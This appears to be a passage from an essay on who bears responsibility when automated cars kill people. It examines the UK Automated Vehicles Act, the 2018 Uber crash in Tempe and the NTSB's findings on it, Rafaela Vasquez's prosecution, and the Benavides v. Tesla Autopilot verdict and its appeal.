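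Under the Act, the occupant has a manual mode but no duty to use it, which is almost the reverse of Tesla's position that its customer is always responsible. The main advantage is that nobody has to work out how quickly a person reading a newspaper could have noticed a child. The disadvantage is that the Act also protects an occupant who sees the child ten seconds before the collision, has a working brake and doesn't bother to press it. She would be responsible for the death under all the main philosophical accounts.

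Parliament did not bring these sections into force when it passed the Act. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027.

### Supervisors who are not driving

Each car authorised under the British Act must have a company responsible for how it drives, according to SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*. If the car can travel without a user-in-charge, a licensed operator must also oversee it.

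Since 2021, Germany has had a similar role, the "technical supervisor", who can switch off a driverless vehicle remotely or approve a manoeuvre it proposes. She does not have to watch the vehicle continuously, and her main duties begin when it alerts her. She therefore does not have to notice a failure that the vehicle does not report, which would be even harder over a video link.

The law is less clear about a safety monitor, an employee who rides in a robotaxi to watch it. In 2017 Texas made the owner of an automated driving system its operator for purposes of traffic law, whether or not anyone is in the car. Under such a rule, the company would be responsible for a missed stop sign. But the rule does not settle whether a monitor who ignored the road could be guilty of a more serious crime. Arizona prosecutors faced that question after the Uber crash of 2018.

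### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, Uber's test car, a modified Volvo, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to supervise the car. Uber required its operators to watch the road, with their hands hovering over the steering wheel and a foot over the brake.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and a camera facing Vasquez. The table is based on the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

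| Seconds before impact | The automated system | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not detected Herzberg | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects her, classes her as a vehicle and places her outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches repeatedly between "vehicle" and "other", and expects her to stay still or move along the next lane | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classes her as a bicycle outside the car's path | Looking down |
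| 1.5 | Classes her as an unknown object partly in its path, and plans to steer round her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises that it can't steer round her, and suppresses braking for a second | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Switches off as Vasquez takes over | Begins to steer |

The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit Herzberg. Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds afterwards.

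Each time the system reclassified Herzberg, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

Uber deliberately added the one-second delay to reduce violent braking for dangers that did not exist, and it relied on the operator to catch the real emergencies. The delay gave the system time to check the danger and the operator time to take over, but the car did not tell the operator that the delay had begun. If the limited braking that Uber allowed could no longer prevent a collision, the system would not brake as hard as it could to soften the impact.

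### Whether Vasquez could have stopped the car

Vasquez looked up about a second before impact, which was too late. The NTSB calculates that the car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact and would have stopped short of Herzberg if the operator had braked fully within the next 1.9 seconds. Allowing for the curve and the lighting, it estimates that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond. It concludes that this would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

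The takeover experiments suggest that this margin is tight. But an operator whose foot was already over the brake should have reacted faster, and the car did not have to stop completely to avoid hitting Herzberg. Volvo simulated its own emergency braking, which would have started only 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 of 20 variations of her movements, the car missed her because slowing it gave her time to walk clear.

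The earlier-fault argument is therefore strong in this case. Vasquez had looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. The NTSB found that her personal phone had streamed a television show throughout the trip. According to NHPR, her lawyers said the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a work messaging program on another phone. On either account, she was occupied with a phone and had not simply drifted into a daydream.

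### What Uber had changed

Uber had removed several protections before the crash. It switched off Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. In late 2017 it also reduced the crew from two operators to one, removing the operator who sat in the passenger seat and made notes on a laptop. The remaining operator had to make the notes on a tablet while behind the wheel, which gave them a reason to look away from the road.

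Cameras faced the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they found 18 operators breaking the ban on phones. Uber dismissed nine of them and retrained the other nine. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's videos, and she had received a reward for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

After the crash, Uber brought back the second operator, turned Volvo's safety systems back on, stopped suppressing emergency braking and installed a camera that sounds a chime when an operator looks away. In Uber's simulation, newer software recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. Better engineering would have given her a wider margin of safety than an attentive operator could.

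The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also listed contributing factors: Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak oversight of operators, its failure to deal with their complacency, the place where Herzberg crossed, and Arizona's lax supervision of testing. The agency does not assign blame or decide legal liability, and federal law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages.

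### Who was prosecuted

Local prosecutors had worked with Uber before, so they passed the case to another county. Polk (2019), that county's chief prosecutor, replied that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. She gave no reasons in her one-page letter. She recommended that an expert establish what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen, and when.

The original prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. Uber had by then settled with Herzberg's family, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez "had one job and one job only". Her lawyer argued that Uber had made a crash inevitable by leaving her alone in the car.

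The prosecutor's remark describes Vasquez's role accurately, and she probably deserved some blame for neglecting it. But she was the only one criminally charged over a death to which her employer had also contributed. In that respect she is like the people in Elish's moral crumple zones, though she was less helpless than most of them. No jury heard the case, so prosecutors alone decided not to charge the company.

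### *Benavides v. Tesla*

A jury considered both driver and manufacturer in *Benavides v. Tesla*. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S home to Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph on that road, but he pressed the accelerator and raised its speed to 62. Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

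The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Chevrolet, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida. It sounded no alarm and did not brake. About 1.65 seconds before the crash, Autopilot shut itself down and displayed a visual alert, but the driver was looking at the floor.

McGee accepted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, which gave him about 11 seconds to act at 62 mph. He also said that he had known it was his job to watch for stop signs, and that nothing had prevented him from avoiding the crash. But he had believed that Autopilot would stop for a parked car.

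The case against Tesla relied on what the company knew and allowed. In three months of ownership, McGee had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving. After a strikeout he often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and resumed Autopilot. On the final trip he had already received one strikeout and was one warning away from another. Tesla recorded all this without significantly restricting his use of the system. According to its manual, the steering function was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the car let him use it on a country road with junctions.

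In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible and McGee 67 percent. It awarded $19.5 million to Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo in compensation from Tesla, plus $200 million in punitive damages, as Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports. McGee had settled with the plaintiffs separately, according to Fortune (2025).

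The jury held McGee mostly responsible for the death but also made Tesla pay for designing a system that let him keep neglecting his duty as the driver. It therefore rejected the idea that the last person able to prevent a death must bear all the responsibility for it.

### The appeal

In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee was the sole cause of the injuries. The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), last updated in July, lists the appeal as pending.

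The plaintiffs argued that the car should have blocked Autopilot on unsuitable roads, used a camera to check that the driver was watching, and braked automatically for obstacles outside its lane. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) replies that these features were not standard in 2019, so ordinary buyers would not have expected them. It adds that braking for obstacles outside the lane could make a car stop for nonexistent threats and be hit from behind.

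The objection about phantom threats is serious, but it does not apply to the camera or the block on unsuitable roads, because neither would make a car brake suddenly. The argument about buyers' expectations also leaves out Benavides Leon and Angulo, who had not bought the car.

McGee's use of the accelerator may matter more. The Chamber argues that he overrode the car's safety features. The two sides agreed that Autopilot was still on to some degree, but disputed whether pressing the pedal had disabled the automatic braking. The same issue arose more recently in Texas, where a Tesla driver crashed into a house and killed a 76-year-old woman. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that the NTSB found he had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator fully. A driver may not realise that pressing a pedal has overridden the machine, or which functions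 it has switched off.

The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have also asked the appeal court to throw out the judgment or, failing that, to cut the punitive damages from nearly five times the compensation to three times, as Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports. The court could therefore reduce the sum substantially and still uphold the finding that Tesla was partly responsible.

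### Testing the prediction about juries

Awad and colleagues predict that jurors will be too lenient on manufacturers when a human and a machine both make mistakes. *Benavides* is a reasonable test of that prediction, since the jury found both McGee and Tesla at fault.

The division of fault fits their experiments, in which people tended to blame the human more, but the damages do not fit the prediction of leniency toward the company. A company's incentive to improve its cars depends on how much it has to pay, and $243 million is not lenient. Whether Tesla's 33 percent share of the fault was too small is a separate question, and answering it requires a view about how much Tesla deserved.

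The jurors also knew far more than people who read a short vignette. Tesla complained in its motion that they had heard about Elon Musk's statements, other accidents and the company's handling of data. This evidence may have angered them in a way that a bare description of the crash would not. If so, people's first reactions to a vignette may predict how a jury divides fault better than they predict how it punishes.

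The verdict against Tesla in the Benavides Leon and Angulo case shows that juries sometimes hold manufacturers liable, but one verdict can't show how often. In the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, the jury cleared Tesla, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. The driver in that case had been drinking, and the claim concerned the people in the Tesla, whereas Benavides Leon and Angulo were bystanders who had never agreed to rely on Autopilot. Either difference could explain why the two juries disagreed.

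Few other juries will decide such cases if Tesla keeps settling them. In September 2026 it settled a lawsuit over the 2023 death of Genesis Mendoza, whose Model S hit a fire engine with Autopilot on. *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that the judge had found the name "Autopilot" misleading and allowed a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation to proceed. Three months before that settlement, Tesla settled a case about a pedestrian's death that involved Full Self-Driving. The Mendoza terms are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether Tesla paid a large sum because it feared another jury or a modest sum to avoid the cost of a trial.

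Awad and colleagues looked to regulators to make up for lenient juries, but some Florida politicians want to protect manufacturers from harsh juries. A state senator proposed a bill to limit the liability of companies that make driver-assistance systems and restrict punitive damages against them. The bill stalled in committee in March 2026, but he can introduce it again in the next session, according to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026).
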